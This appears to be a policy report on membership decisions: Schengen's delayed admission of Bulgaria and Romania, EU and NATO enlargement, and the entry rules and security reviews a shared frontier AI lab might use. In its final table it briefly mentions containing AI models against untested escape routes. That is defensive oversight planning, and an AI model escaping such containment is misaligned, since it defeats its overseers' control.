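Eurac Research's *Schengen-Veto* reports that Austrian police estimated that 5,000 people had come through Bulgaria, Romania and Hungary, and 15,000 through Serbia, Romania and Hungary. Romania put its share of irregular migrants at only about 3%. In *Schengen-Blockade*, Krisper and Scherak (2022) cite a broader interior ministry estimate that about 55,000 had passed through Bulgaria, Romania or both. The two, both opposition members of parliament, asked Karner for his evidence.

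Karner (2023) answered with data from interviews and from Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database. A Eurodac match shows that another country registered someone before they reached Austria. The last column adds the Commission's figures, which the German government gave to the Bundestag, for irregular crossings in 2022, including attempts.

| Country | Eurodac matches in Austria, January to November 2022 | Asylum seekers who named it as their first country in Europe | Irregular crossings |
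|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 8,957 | More than 25% | 1,900 |
| Greece | 7,613 | Almost 35% | 15,568 |
| Romania | 1,477 | No figure given | 3,560 |
| Croatia | 265 | No figure given | 24,401 |
| Hungary | 261 | No figure given | 268,792 |
| Serbia | Not in Eurodac | 29% | Not listed |

The figures support Austria's concern about Bulgaria much better than its concern about Romania. Even so, more asylum seekers had entered Europe through Greece, which was already in Schengen. The 55,000 estimate also looks high. A quarter of 110,000 applicants is 27,500, and adding the 15,000 who supposedly came through Serbia and Romania gives only 42,500, even if the two groups don't overlap.

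Karner was right that a small number of matches does not prove that few people passed through a country. More than 90% of the asylum seekers in his interview sample had travelled through Hungary, but there were only 261 Hungarian matches. He also said that smugglers often took people from Serbia briefly into Romania before they crossed into Hungary, so Romania might never have registered them. But the same figures show that the clearest failure to register migrants was in Hungary, a Schengen member since 2007, and keeping Bulgaria and Romania out did nothing to make Hungary register more people.

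Austria's approval of Croatia is also hard to reconcile with a general objection to enlargement. Croatia had far more irregular crossings than Bulgaria and Romania together in the Commission's figures, although few of the migrants in Austria seem to have come through Croatia. The crossing figures are unreliable for such comparisons. Bulgaria's interior ministry counted 85,000 attempts to cross from Türkiye in the summer of 2022 alone, compared with the 1,900 in the table.

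Austria could have made the better argument that opening the border between Romania and Hungary might attract smugglers, even if few used it at the time. There is some evidence for this from Croatia. AIDA's *Access to the territory and push backs*, part of a European database on asylum, reports that after Croatia joined Schengen, migrants increasingly travelled through it instead of through Romania and Hungary because the journey became easier and cheaper.

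Some of the pressure on Austria came from Serbia's visa policy, and changing that policy reduced it quickly, which a veto on Bulgaria and Romania could not do. Indians and Tunisians had been able to fly to Serbia without a visa and continue overland. Almost 2,500 Tunisians applied for asylum in Austria in October 2022, but about 170 did in December, after Serbia ended visa-free entry for them. Applications from Indians fell from about 250 in the first week of January 2023, just after Serbia ended their visa-free entry, to 12 in the last week of that month.

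Romania Insider's *Austria maintains veto against Romania’s accession to Schengen, foreign minister says* reports that Romanian critics accused Austria's governing People's Party of using migration to hold off the far-right Freedom Party. That may well have been part of the motive, but the opposition Social Democrats supported the veto too.

### What ended the block

Austria agreed to a partial opening in December 2023. It had asked for more guards and equipment at the outer borders, continued checks at the land borders, and a commitment from Bulgaria and Romania to take back more asylum seekers. The last demand partly repeated an existing duty. G4Media explains that under the EU's Dublin rules, a country may already have to take back people who passed through it before applying for asylum elsewhere.

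The Council lifted checks at airports and seaports on 31 March 2024 but kept them at land borders. *Council Decision (EU) 2024/3212 of 12 December 2024* (Council of the EU, 2024) attributes this two-step approach to "technical and operational reasons", although the land checks had stayed mainly because of Austria's opposition.

Austria withdrew its veto on 22 November 2024, after the countries involved adopted a joint plan to secure the outer borders, according to Agence Europe's *Schengen area, Member States approve decision to lift last land controls*. They agreed to send at least 100 border guards to the frontier between Bulgaria and Türkiye, and to keep some checks at the Hungarian-Romanian and Romanian-Bulgarian borders for an initial six months. Austria's own asylum problem had also eased by then, with applications down to about 59,000 in 2023.

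The concessions added protection at the Turkish border, but they did not correct any fault the evaluation had found. The Council's final decision still relied on the European Parliament's 2011 opinion. The original clearance had never legally expired, although some members no longer trusted it as evidence.

### The effects of waiting

The delay kept lorries queuing at the borders and soured relations with Austria. Romania called its ambassador home for consultations, and its state road company announced it was closing its accounts with Austrian-owned banks. OSW expected the veto to strengthen Eurosceptic parties in both countries. It noted that Romanians had generally understood criticism of their courts but saw Austria's claims about migration as unfounded.

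A long wait also reduces what a promise of admission is worth to a candidate. Suppose a government values membership at 100 and discounts future benefits by 5% a year. If it expects to join thirteen and a half years after clearance, the reward at the time of clearance is worth only

100 / 1.05^13.5 ≈ 52.

Reforms that cost 60 would be worthwhile if admission followed immediately, but not after such a wait. Governments facing an election soon may discount the future even more steeply.

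The experts found in 2022 that Bulgaria and Romania had both strengthened their border systems since 2011, contrary to what this calculation might suggest. The two countries had already paid for much of the work and had their own reasons to control their borders. Their experience may do more to discourage a later candidate that has not yet spent the money. Such a candidate has seen members ask for court reform after a successful border evaluation, then for newer evidence, and then for help with another country's asylum numbers.

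### Since full entry

EU law requires a new evaluation within a year after a country starts to apply the Schengen rules in full. Full entry therefore brought Bulgaria and Romania back into the regular system of checks, which they had been outside since 2011.

The available migration figures do not suggest that opening the land borders caused a surge in migration. Asylum applications in 2025 fell by 68% in Bulgaria and 50% in Romania, according to AIDA (2026). These falls do not prove that border control improved, because applications fell in 22 of the 27 EU countries, and people who pass through Bulgaria or Romania may never apply there. But if many more people had been travelling through the two countries to Austria, applications there should have risen, and they also fell sharply.

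## Fast-tracked and frozen candidates

Finland joined NATO less than eleven months after it applied, without a Membership Action Plan, and the EU made Ukraine and Moldova candidates within four months of their applications. By contrast, Bulgaria and Romania waited thirteen and a half years for full Schengen membership after passing their review, and other countries have spent a decade or more at a single stage.

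Two common explanations for why some candidates are fast-tracked and others frozen are merit (how well a country meets the institution's conditions) and geopolitics (how its admission would affect the members' security and influence).

| Candidate | Institution | Stages and dates | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | NATO | Applied 18 May 2022, protocol signed 5 July 2022 | Member since 4 April 2023 |
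| Ukraine | EU | Applied 28 February 2022, candidate 23 June 2022, talks began June 2024 | Four of six clusters open |
| Moldova | EU | Applied 3 March 2022, candidate 23 June 2022, talks began June 2024 | Four of six clusters open |
| Georgia | EU | Applied 3 March 2022, candidate December 2023 | Halted since 2024 |
| Türkiye | EU | Applied April 1987, candidate December 1999, talks began October 2005 | At a standstill since 2018 |
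| North Macedonia | EU | Applied March 2004, candidate December 2005, screening began July 2022 | No cluster open |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | NATO | Invited into the Membership Action Plan April 2010 | Still in the plan |
| Georgia and Ukraine | NATO | Promised membership April 2008 | No invitation |

### Finland's head start

Finland had done most of the preparation for NATO membership before it applied. It had been a NATO partner since 1994 and an EU member since 1995. Its troops had served in NATO operations in Kosovo and Afghanistan, it could mobilise about 280,000 people in wartime, and it already had an agreement with NATO on protecting classified information. The accession talks took one day, and the allies signed the protocol the next day.

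Finland would have been almost as well prepared to join NATO five years earlier, but it did not want to. In January 2022, polls found that fewer than 30% of Finns supported membership. By May, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 76% did. The allies had so little to discuss because Finland was already well prepared, but the invasion was the reason it applied when it did.

By the end of September 2022, 28 of the 30 allies had ratified Finland's accession. Finland then waited six more months for the other two, Hungary and Türkiye, which kept Sweden waiting even longer.

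### Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia in 2022

Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia applied to the EU within a few days of one another. All three had signed association agreements in 2014 that committed them to adopting much of EU law. Georgia had the best reputation on corruption, with 55 points out of 100 in Transparency International's 2021 index, against 36 for Moldova and 32 for Ukraine. Yet in June 2022 the EU's leaders made Ukraine and Moldova candidates and told Georgia to carry out more reforms first.

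The war explains the pace, since Türkiye had waited more than twelve years for the same status. It does less to explain why the leaders left Georgia out, because Russian troops occupy part of Georgia too. The Commission was worried about where Georgian politics was heading, and later events justified the worry. In 2024 Georgia's parliament passed a law requiring many groups with foreign funding to register, and that November the government put off accession talks until the end of 2028.

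The EU made Georgia a candidate in December 2023 and set nine further steps for it to take. In November 2026 the Commission found that Georgia still fell short on them and called it "a candidate country in name only", according to The Brussels Times. Geopolitics probably did outweigh merit in this case, and granting candidate status early did not produce the reforms.

Granting candidate status requires little of the members, so they can do it quickly as a political signal. After becoming a candidate, Ukraine waited almost four years for its first negotiating cluster to open.

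### Why the others stopped

A dispute over Cyprus, an EU member that Türkiye does not recognise, slowed Türkiye's accession talks. In 2005 Türkiye agreed to extend its customs union to the newer EU members, but it refused to open its ports to Cypriot ships, so the EU suspended eight negotiating chapters in December 2006. Cyprus and France, whose president at the time opposed Turkish membership in principle, later blocked several more. Türkiye has opened 16 of the 35 chapters and provisionally closed one.

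Democratic standards became a larger obstacle after the failed coup of 2016, when the Turkish government jailed or dismissed tens of thousands of people. EU ministers declared the talks at a standstill in June 2018. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reports that in 2026 the Commission still listed the customs obligation as unmet.

Türkiye's accession talks have stalled despite its strategic value. Yeni Şafak's *EU report highlights Türkiye's strategic weight as talks stall* (2026) quotes the Commission on the country's "crucial geostrategic location" and notes that it has NATO's second-largest army. The Commission also considers Türkiye well advanced towards a functioning market economy. But EU members can get much of what they want from Türkiye, including cooperation on migration and defence, without making it a member.

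North Macedonia's delay has little to do with merit, since it began with Greece's veto and continues over a constitutional amendment that Bulgaria demanded.

Bosnia and Herzegovina's problem at NATO is mostly internal. The allies invited it into the Membership Action Plan on condition that it register its military sites as property of the central state. Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of the country, disputed the transfers and declared itself militarily neutral in 2017. The unmet condition that reviewers see stems from a disagreement within the country over whether to join NATO at all.

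At NATO's Bucharest summit in April 2008, the United States wanted to offer Georgia and Ukraine a Membership Action Plan. Germany and France opposed this, partly because of Georgia's territorial conflicts, low public support for membership in Ukraine, and how Russia might react. As a compromise, the allies declared that both countries would become members but gave no date, and Russia invaded Georgia four months later.

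In 2023 NATO dropped the requirement that Ukraine complete a Membership Action Plan but did not invite it to join, which is good evidence that unfinished reforms were not the main obstacle. The war led the EU to move faster on Ukraine's candidacy, but NATO hesitated because its members might have had to fight Russia as soon as Ukraine joined. Geopolitics can therefore speed up or stop the same country's accession, depending on what admission commits the members to.

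### What the statistical studies found

Plümper, Schneider and Troeger studied the EU's eastern enlargement in a 2006 article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, measuring separately whether each post-communist country applied and whether the EU accepted it. They used a Heckman model, which corrects for applicants not being a random selection of countries. Countries that were more democratic and further along with economic reform were more likely to apply. Among applicants, the EU's decision depended largely on how much progress it saw in their adoption of EU law.

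These results support the merit explanation, but politics may still affect which countries seek membership, because a government on poor terms with the members may never apply. The study also covers few countries and ends long before the applications of 2022.

Davis and Tyler Pratt give geopolitics more weight in their study of 231 economic organisations from 1949 to 2014. They use a mixture model, which estimates how many membership decisions each of two rival explanations fits better. Geopolitics accounted for nearly half of the decisions, and economic considerations such as trade accounted for the rest.

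The two studies are compatible, because few of Davis's organisations review candidates as closely as the EU does. Members' political interests may determine which countries get a serious review, and the candidate's reforms may then determine how the review goes. Finland and, so far, Ukraine fit this account well. North Macedonia does not, because Greece blocked it after a favourable review.

### What a freeze does to reform

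Under the external incentives model, a frozen candidate should reform less, because its government expects to be kept out whatever it does. Türkiye's record partly fits this prediction. Between 2001 and 2004, when accession talks were approaching, its parliament abolished the death penalty, allowed broadcasting in Kurdish and reduced the army's role in government. Reform slowed as membership came to seem less likely. In German Marshall Fund surveys, the share of Turks who thought EU membership would be a good thing fell from 73% in 2004 to 38% in 2010.

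But the slowdown began around 2005, before the EU suspended any chapters, and the worst decline came a decade later. The ruling party's interests had also changed. At first, EU conditions helped it weaken the generals, who had forced out an earlier government in 1997. Once the army was no longer a threat, independent courts and a free press would mainly have limited the party's own power. The government therefore had more to lose from the reforms just as the promise of membership became less credible, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

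North Macedonia gives a somewhat clearer test, because the veto came from outside while its reviews were still favourable. The Commission was still recommending that talks open in autumn 2014. In 2015 the opposition released recordings which suggested that the authorities had illegally wiretapped about 20,000 people, and the Commission then made its recommendation conditional on settling the crisis and on urgent reforms. That government had taken office in 2006, three years before the veto, so the veto did not bring it to power, but the EU had little to offer that might have restrained it.

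Reform in North Macedonia picked up after the government changed in 2017, and the new leaders accepted the change of name. But in October 2019 France blocked the opening of accession talks, and Bulgaria vetoed them a year later. The settlement with Greece has since come under strain. According to HuffPost Greece, the Commission found in 2026 that ministers and senior officials sometimes avoid the country's constitutional name. But North Macedonia still aligns fully with EU foreign policy, so a freeze does not end all compliance. Governments seem to keep complying where they face little domestic opposition or want the policy for their own reasons.

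### Gradual integration

Because freezes are damaging, EU governments have looked for something to offer between candidacy and membership. Under gradual integration, a candidate takes part in particular EU policies as it meets the requirements for each. This already happens on a small scale. Ukraine is in the EU's mobile-roaming area, and Western Balkan countries have been able to join its system for euro payments.

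On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed doing this more systematically. It wants to list what every EU policy area, agency and programme could offer candidates and when, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Everything you need to know about EU's first step* (2026). Participation would depend on results, and the EU could withdraw it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission adopts documents on EU preparation for future enlargement* reports. Supporters argue that voters would see benefits before a long process ends and officials would practise applying EU rules. Members could also watch a candidate apply those rules before giving it a vote.

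Critics fear that the arrangement would leave candidates waiting permanently for membership. BCSDN, a Balkan network of civil-society groups, also cites a warning from the research group BiEPAG that the EU might end up rewarding limited reforms.

A simple calculation shows when that would happen. Suppose a government values membership at 100 and avoiding the remaining reforms at 50, and sees a 0.6 chance of admission if it completes them. If the EU holds back every benefit until entry, the expected reward for reforming is 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is more than 50, so the government reforms. If the EU hands over benefits worth 40 in advance and never takes them back, only 60 is left to gain. The expected reward falls to 0.6 × 60 = 36, and the government stops reforming because that is less than 50.

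Now suppose the government expects to lose the early benefits with probability *q* if it stalls. Reform is worthwhile when

40*q* + 36 > 50,

so *q* must be above 0.35. For a candidate that sees only a 0.3 chance of admission, *q* must be above 0.8. Gradual integration can therefore strengthen the incentive to reform, but for a nearly frozen candidate the threat to withdraw benefits has to be very credible. The EU has not often been quick to impose such penalties.

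Ukraine is the hardest case because of its farms. Officials told The Kyiv Independent that full EU rules could raise Ukrainian farmers' costs enough to price them out of world markets, but that exempting them would undermine fair competition inside the EU. The Commission suggested limits on subsidies and on market access for sensitive products. Ukraine has indicated that it will not accept restrictions on its place in the single market, according to Mondaq.

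### Early membership with fewer rights

Under the other option, a country joins first and receives its full rights later, as it meets the remaining conditions. In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels and the European Policy Centre in Belgrade published a detailed version, called staged accession. Countries with moderate Commission grades would get half of a member's funding and a limited role in the institutions, and those with better grades would get three-quarters of the funding. In the third stage a country would join with full funding and a vote but no veto, and it would receive full rights in the last stage.

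The attraction is that the EU would keep something to offer after entry, when its leverage usually drops. The EU also has experience with partial membership, since most countries that joined in 2004 had to wait for free movement of their workers and for full farm subsidies. Christina Schneider, who co-wrote the 2006 study, argued in a later book that such temporary limits made past enlargements possible because they protected the members that stood to lose most.

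In spring 2026 the Commission considered a faster form of accession, "reverse enlargement", in which some candidates would have joined at once with limited and reversible rights. Il Foglio's *The EU has lost its enthusiasm for enlargement* (2026) reports that the idea arose when the Trump administration included Ukraine's accession in a possible peace plan with Russia, and that the Commission dropped the idea after some large member states strongly objected. Member states had reason to be cautious, because a country with weak courts would have joined and the EU has no procedure for expelling a member. Candidates also had reason to worry that existing members might never agree to grant them the missing rights.

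German proposals stop short of membership. According to the Italian research centre CeSPI, Chancellor Friedrich Merz revived the idea of an "associated member", particularly for Ukraine. *EU-Erweiterung* (Lippert, von Ondarza and Seebass, 2026) proposes a new type of accession association to anchor Ukraine in the EU and treats the Western Balkans as the regular case.

The Commission's October proposal rules out two-tier membership. New members would have normal voting rights, apart from a voluntary promise not to block other candidates over bilateral disputes. For the first 15 years, however, the EU would not need unanimity, as it does now, to suspend a new member's votes and funds after serious democratic backsliding, according to Mondaq.

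If the EU withholds a right from a new member, that member has to show that it deserves the right, and it goes without if the other members deadlock. If the EU can only suspend the right, the other members have to agree that a serious breach has occurred, so a deadlock lets the offender keep it. The EU's slow response to Hungary suggests that relying on suspension will be weaker in practice, though fairer to a country that keeps its promises.

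At their summit on 15 and 16 October 2026, the EU's leaders adopted neither model. They took note of the Commission's paper and asked ministers to examine all of it, according to Deschide.md's *Consiliul European cere reforme pentru extinderea UE*. WAM's *EU leaders call for urgent action to curb energy prices, boost competitiveness* (2026) reports that they also called enlargement a "geostrategic investment" while insisting it remained based on merit. Their approach did not change, according to The New Union Post's *European Council left EU enlargement without a real strategy* (2026). In November the Commission went ahead with a common framework for gradual integration, and the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said talks with candidates about which policies they could join would start in the first quarter of 2027.

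## Who could join a shared AI lab under existing proposals

No group of governments yet runs a shared frontier AI lab. Seven European states launched a joint research lab on 2 December 2026, but it will not start work until 2027 and may publish much of what it produces. The other shared labs in this section are proposals. The most detailed proposal specifies who would vote on admitting a new member but not who would examine the applicant.

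### Different labs under one name

People who call for a "CERN for AI" have different kinds of lab in mind. The 1953 convention of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, requires it to make its results generally available and bars it from military work. A state that joins gains contracts for its companies and a say in the research, but few secrets. A lab that trained a frontier model and shared the weights only with its members would give a new member something far more useful to a spy or an arms programme.

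| Type of project | What a new member gains | What a bad member could do | Entry conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that publishes its work | A say over research and budgets | Waste money or steer projects to its own firms | Payment and acceptance of the rules |
| Shared computing centre | Time on the machines | Misuse that time or attack the network | Rules on users and computer security as well |
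| Lab that guards model weights | Access to unreleased models and methods | Leak or copy a model | A full security review |

The European Commission has chosen the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Anyone, including a hostile government, could download and use the finished model without joining the consortium, so its weights would not need protection from new members.

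A proposal's name is therefore a poor guide to how strict its entry conditions should be. One institution may also do several of these things, and the conditions can then differ between its parts.

### The Centre for Future Generations' design

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a European version in some detail. The lab would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, mostly for data centres. It would share some research openly and license its unreleased models to trusted companies.

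The founders would come from the EU and the European Economic Area, which adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join them, since all three have strong AI research and could contribute substantial funds. Later applicants could enter at one of two levels:

| | Full member | Partial member |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No |
| Access | Models in the upper security tier | Lower-security work, such as products run in the cloud and non-sensitive basic research |
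| Payment | Substantially more | Less |
| Criteria | Stricter | Lighter |

Petropoulos and colleagues leave open whether the membership criteria should include democracy, human rights and the rule of law. They would also screen companies separately from states. The lab could refuse a firm from a full member state if the firm had worrying ties to an untrusted government. Universities and businesses from non-member states could take part in particular programmes under strict security rules.

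An existing member, the "champion", would act as each applicant's main contact, as in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, the trade agreement founded by Singapore, Chile and New Zealand from which the idea comes. The members would then vote on the applicant. Strategic decisions, including the lab's policy on expansion, could require both a supermajority of all full members and a supermajority of the founders. The founders would negotiate the exact threshold.

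Each member state would also nominate someone to the lab's governing board, and a supermajority would have to approve that person. The other members could admit a state and still reject its nominee. The approval vote might keep out an official with links to a foreign intelligence service, but members who had opposed a state's admission and lost could also use it to continue the dispute.

### What the design leaves out

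Petropoulos and colleagues propose two boards of independent experts, one to check that the lab keeps to its mission and one to advise on releasing models and audit the lab's safety rules. Either might be able to assess a candidate state's security, but the proposal doesn't assign anyone to examine candidates. It also doesn't specify what evidence a candidate would have to provide, or how a partial member could become a full one.

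The champion could explain the rules to an applicant and warn it about weak points, but it would be a poor reviewer, since it would probably have volunteered because it wanted the applicant in. Davis's golf-club comparison would fit this lab quite well, because a country with a well-placed friend could get a hearing sooner than one with better security but no friend. The lab could keep the champion as an adviser and have others assess the applicant.

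The founders would not go through the admission procedure. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the founders from outside the EU to show that the admission criteria work in practice and to set a precedent for later members. But the designers already trust these states, so admitting them would reveal little about whether the criteria can screen out an unsuitable candidate. Describing them as trusted partners in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is also weak evidence, because a good record in civilian research doesn't show that a government can keep a foreign intelligence service away from model weights.

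Speed is part of the reason for this gap. The think tank recommends setting up the lab as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas the OECD's committees took about four and a half years to review Romania. A lab that opened within a year could examine its founders only briefly, although it could withhold its most sensitive models from them until it had examined them properly.

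The design is stronger on what happens after entry. Members could suspend a state's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it for offences such as passing on technology without permission. The governance plan could also require wider security clearances and more vetting once the lab's models passed agreed levels of danger, so a state that qualified in the first year might have to qualify again. This would deal with the growing danger of sharing the models. Most of the older institutions do not have this problem, since treaty commitments and border posts do not become much more dangerous to share from one year to the next.

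### A US-led partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies, concentrating the work at facilities with extensive security controls. The partnership would start with a pilot project, increase its funding based on the results, bring in the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

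The proposed lab would be one of four linked institutions. Under the other three, each government would regulate frontier AI at home, an international agency would certify that regulation, and states without a certificate could not import advanced AI chips. To be certified, a government would have to show, for instance, that its companies assessed the risks of a large training run in advance and protected the model weights from theft.

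A certificate of this kind could also be an entry condition for the lab. A body outside the group that votes on admission would issue it, and candidates would know what it required. But it would mainly show how a state supervised private companies. It would not show whether the state's own ministries could keep secrets or whether the officials it sent to the lab were loyal. Estonia, for example, had the required offices for protecting secrets while Herman Simm was selling documents to Russia.

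Belfield sees access to advanced chips as a key reason for states to take part. On the external incentives model, this gives the partnership good leverage, because the reward is large and the members can withhold it. He assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and acknowledges that the proposals would be much less attractive if new methods made training cheaper or easier to spread across many sites. A candidate would then have less reason to accept demanding conditions.

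Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has suggested the satellite organisation Intelsat as a different model for a shared project. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 and opened it to any member of the International Telecommunication Union. Votes depended on investment. The United States began with about 61%, and the founders limited the share that later members could take so that the country kept its majority.

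Intelsat could admit almost any country because members mainly bought a service. A country could send telephone calls through a satellite without learning how to build one. A shared AI lab could similarly let most members use a model through the cloud while a few states kept the weights. This arrangement is close to partial membership in the European design. It would make admission much less risky, but members who paid a large share of the costs might not accept it for long.

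### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest thing to a shared lab that governments have launched. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded it, working with the European Commission, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a communiqué from the Élysée, the French president's office. They announced it at a technology summit in Paris.

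The states in the initiative are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a public body that will pool their computing capacity. The consortium will own the lab, which will be a non-profit European company. Libnanews reports that the lab will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help select its managers.

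The first phase is worth more than €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations' lab would cost over three years. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have pledged about €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering a further 100 million graphics-processor hours a year, equal to roughly 11,400 processors running nonstop (100 million ÷ 8,760 hours). Belfield projected that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of processors.

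Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the lab will work on frontier AI models, starting in the second quarter of 2027. The planned research goes beyond chatbots to models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for scientific discovery. So the lab may be at the frontier of some research fields without training the most capable general-purpose systems.

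The consortium will be open to other states. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish report, adds that the initiative is open to new partners and that the lab will follow open-science principles. Neither Libnanews nor Super Express mentions a security condition for joining. The founders may still add one, since they have yet to set up either body. EU law lets further member states join an EDIC on fair and reasonable terms, which its statutes must set out. The founders could probably justify a security condition under that rule, but writing it into the first statutes would be easier than adding it when a particular state applied.

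Whether they need one depends on what the lab publishes. Libnanews notes that the founders have not decided how they will license results, models or model parameters. If the lab releases everything, light conditions will be enough. If it reserves some models for companies to commercialise, as the founders' interest in new businesses suggests it might, a new member could gain access to work that outsiders cannot see. It would be better for the founders to settle this before the consortium grows, because states that had joined on easy terms could vote against stricter ones.

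### How governments join Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led group focused on AI supply chains, illustrates how governments admit one another to AI groups today. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners that included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed its declaration in January 2026, followed by India in February.

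The declaration is a non-binding statement on secure supply chains for chips, minerals and other inputs. A government joins by signing it, and the text sets no requirements for its export controls or computer security. India did not take part in the first signing but joined within weeks of announcing a trade deal with Washington. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that relations with the United States mattered more than any change in India's technology controls.

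Quick admission does little harm in a group like this, because signing gives members no access to anyone's models. It would be a poor precedent for a lab that protects model weights. Governments might still follow it, because states that already belong to a political group with the founders will expect an invitation to join the lab.

### Who could block a candidate

The voting rule determines how far a single member can use admission for its own purposes. Suppose a lab has seven founders and five later members, and requires two-thirds for every supermajority vote. Suppose also that each member independently has a 5% chance of a serious dispute with a given candidate, and votes no if it has one.

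| Rule for admitting a state | Smallest group that can block | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member | 46% |
| Two-thirds of all members | Any five members | About 0.02% |
| Two-thirds of all members and two-thirds of founders | Three founders, or any five members | About 0.4% |
| Two-thirds of all members and every founder | One founder, or all five later members | 30% |

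Requiring every founder's consent keeps most of the risk of unanimity, because any one founder can still block an applicant, though other members cannot. Under the double supermajority, which resembles the Centre for Future Generations' rule for strategic decisions, a founder with a grievance has to persuade two others. The second vote, among the founders, makes no difference when the lab opens, because they are the only members, but it later prevents newcomers from outvoting them.

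The calculation treats objections as independent, but governments often support an ally's objection or trade their votes. A supermajority also gives less protection against a dispute with a powerful member. If the lab weights votes partly by investment, as Petropoulos and colleagues suggest, a large contributor gets closer to a veto. Take the seven founders on their own, with half of the votes shared equally and half according to money. A founder that pays 40% of the budget has

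0.5 × 1/7 + 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 27%

of the votes, so it needs only one ally to block a candidate. If it pays more than about 52%, it can block alone. In a US-led lab with voting of this kind, the United States would probably have a veto whatever the rules called it.

### The disputes members would bring

The Centre for Future Generations would accept three countries from outside the European Economic Area as founders. Two of them, Switzerland and Britain, have already lost access to European research over disputes unrelated to the quality of their laboratories' work. The EU kept Switzerland out of full participation in Horizon Europe after the Swiss government abandoned talks in 2021 on a wider agreement with the EU. It also delayed Britain's participation until 2024, for much of that time because of a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland.

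Disputes between neighbours, which hold up EU enlargement, could also delay admission to a European lab. If every EU and EEA state joined with the three others, the lab would have 33 founders. If admission required unanimity, Cyprus could refuse Türkiye, and Hungary could ask Ukraine for another concession. Under a two-thirds rule, either country would need eleven allies to block a candidate. In a US-led lab, the conditions might concern trade, defence spending or a candidate's Chinese suppliers. President Trump has already made a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel.

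Commercial rivalry would probably matter more in an AI lab than in NATO. A member whose companies sold AI systems might object to a candidate with a strong competitor, or demand that the next data centre be built on its territory. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments with influence over research funding would favour their domestic industries, and admission votes would give those governments another way to do so.

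Some objections will be about security, though, and a majority may be wrong to overrule them. An applicant's neighbour may know that the applicant's intelligence service is compromised but be unable to reveal how it found out. In NATO, an ally that distrusts a newcomer can share less with it. Members of a lab could not do the same with a model they had trained together, because nobody can remove one country's contribution from the weights.

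A lab could therefore decide membership by double supermajority and access to the weights by a separate security review. Members with secret evidence could give it to the reviewers instead of casting an unexplained veto. The vote should not be able to replace the review, because governments that want to admit a friendly state may be just as willing to overlook its weak security.

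## What a review of a state's AI security could verify

If a shared AI lab decides membership by vote and access to model weights by a separate security review, its reviewers could use methods from older institutions. NATO inspectors trace classified documents through registries, IAEA peer-review missions watch how guards and equipment protect nuclear material, and American officials compared Australian and British export controls with their own. But none of these reviewers had to count computer chips or judge whether a country could keep an AI model under control.

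The table lists what reviewers could examine. The time limits are rough estimates because no shared frontier lab has yet reviewed a candidate state.

| Object | Evidence to demand | Method | Goes stale | Stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control and secrecy law | Statutes, permits, prosecutions | Documents, track record | When the law changes; yearly for enforcement | Secret orders and exemptions |
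| Responsible agencies | Budgets, staff numbers, incident files | Documents, interviews, drills | In a year, or after a change of government | Private instructions from ministers |
| Vetting of staff | Rules, refusals, a sample of files | Documents, interviews | In months for any one person | Whether a given person is loyal |
| Data centres and networks | Designs, access logs, earlier test reports | Site visit, penetration test | In weeks or months | Unknown flaws, stray copies of weights |
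| Chip inventories | Purchase records, serial numbers | Count on site, remote checks | In days or weeks | Chips the state never declared |
| Capacity to test models | Past results, staff, equipment | Trial on a model the reviewers know | With the next generation of models | Dangerous abilities nobody tested for |
| Capacity to contain models | Network maps, shutdown records | Live exercise | With each new model or tool | Escape routes nobody has tried |

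### Laws, agencies and staff

Reviewers could start by asking the candidate's lawyers whether specific cases would require a permit, such as an engineer sending model weights abroad, a foreign colleague using the model from inside the country, or a foreign company renting the chips over the internet. The answers would reveal gaps in the rules, and the reviewers could then ask for records of permits and prosecutions in similar cases. A candidate with a small AI industry may have none, so reviewers might have to look at how it controls other sensitive technology.

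Some laws do the opposite and let a government demand secrets from its own citizens or companies. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that China requires newly found software flaws to be reported to the state before the affected company hears of them. A candidate might have a law obliging its citizens, including the engineers it sent to the lab, to help its intelligence services. Reviewers can find such a law if the candidate has published it.

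Drills are a good way to test the agencies that enforce these laws. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to its top officials. In its first year, the time a critical report took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Reviewers could stage a mock theft of weights at a candidate's data centre and time how long the warning takes to reach the lab. The drill would test the agency's equipment and routine, but it would not show whether a minister would let the agency report a real theft that embarrassed the government.

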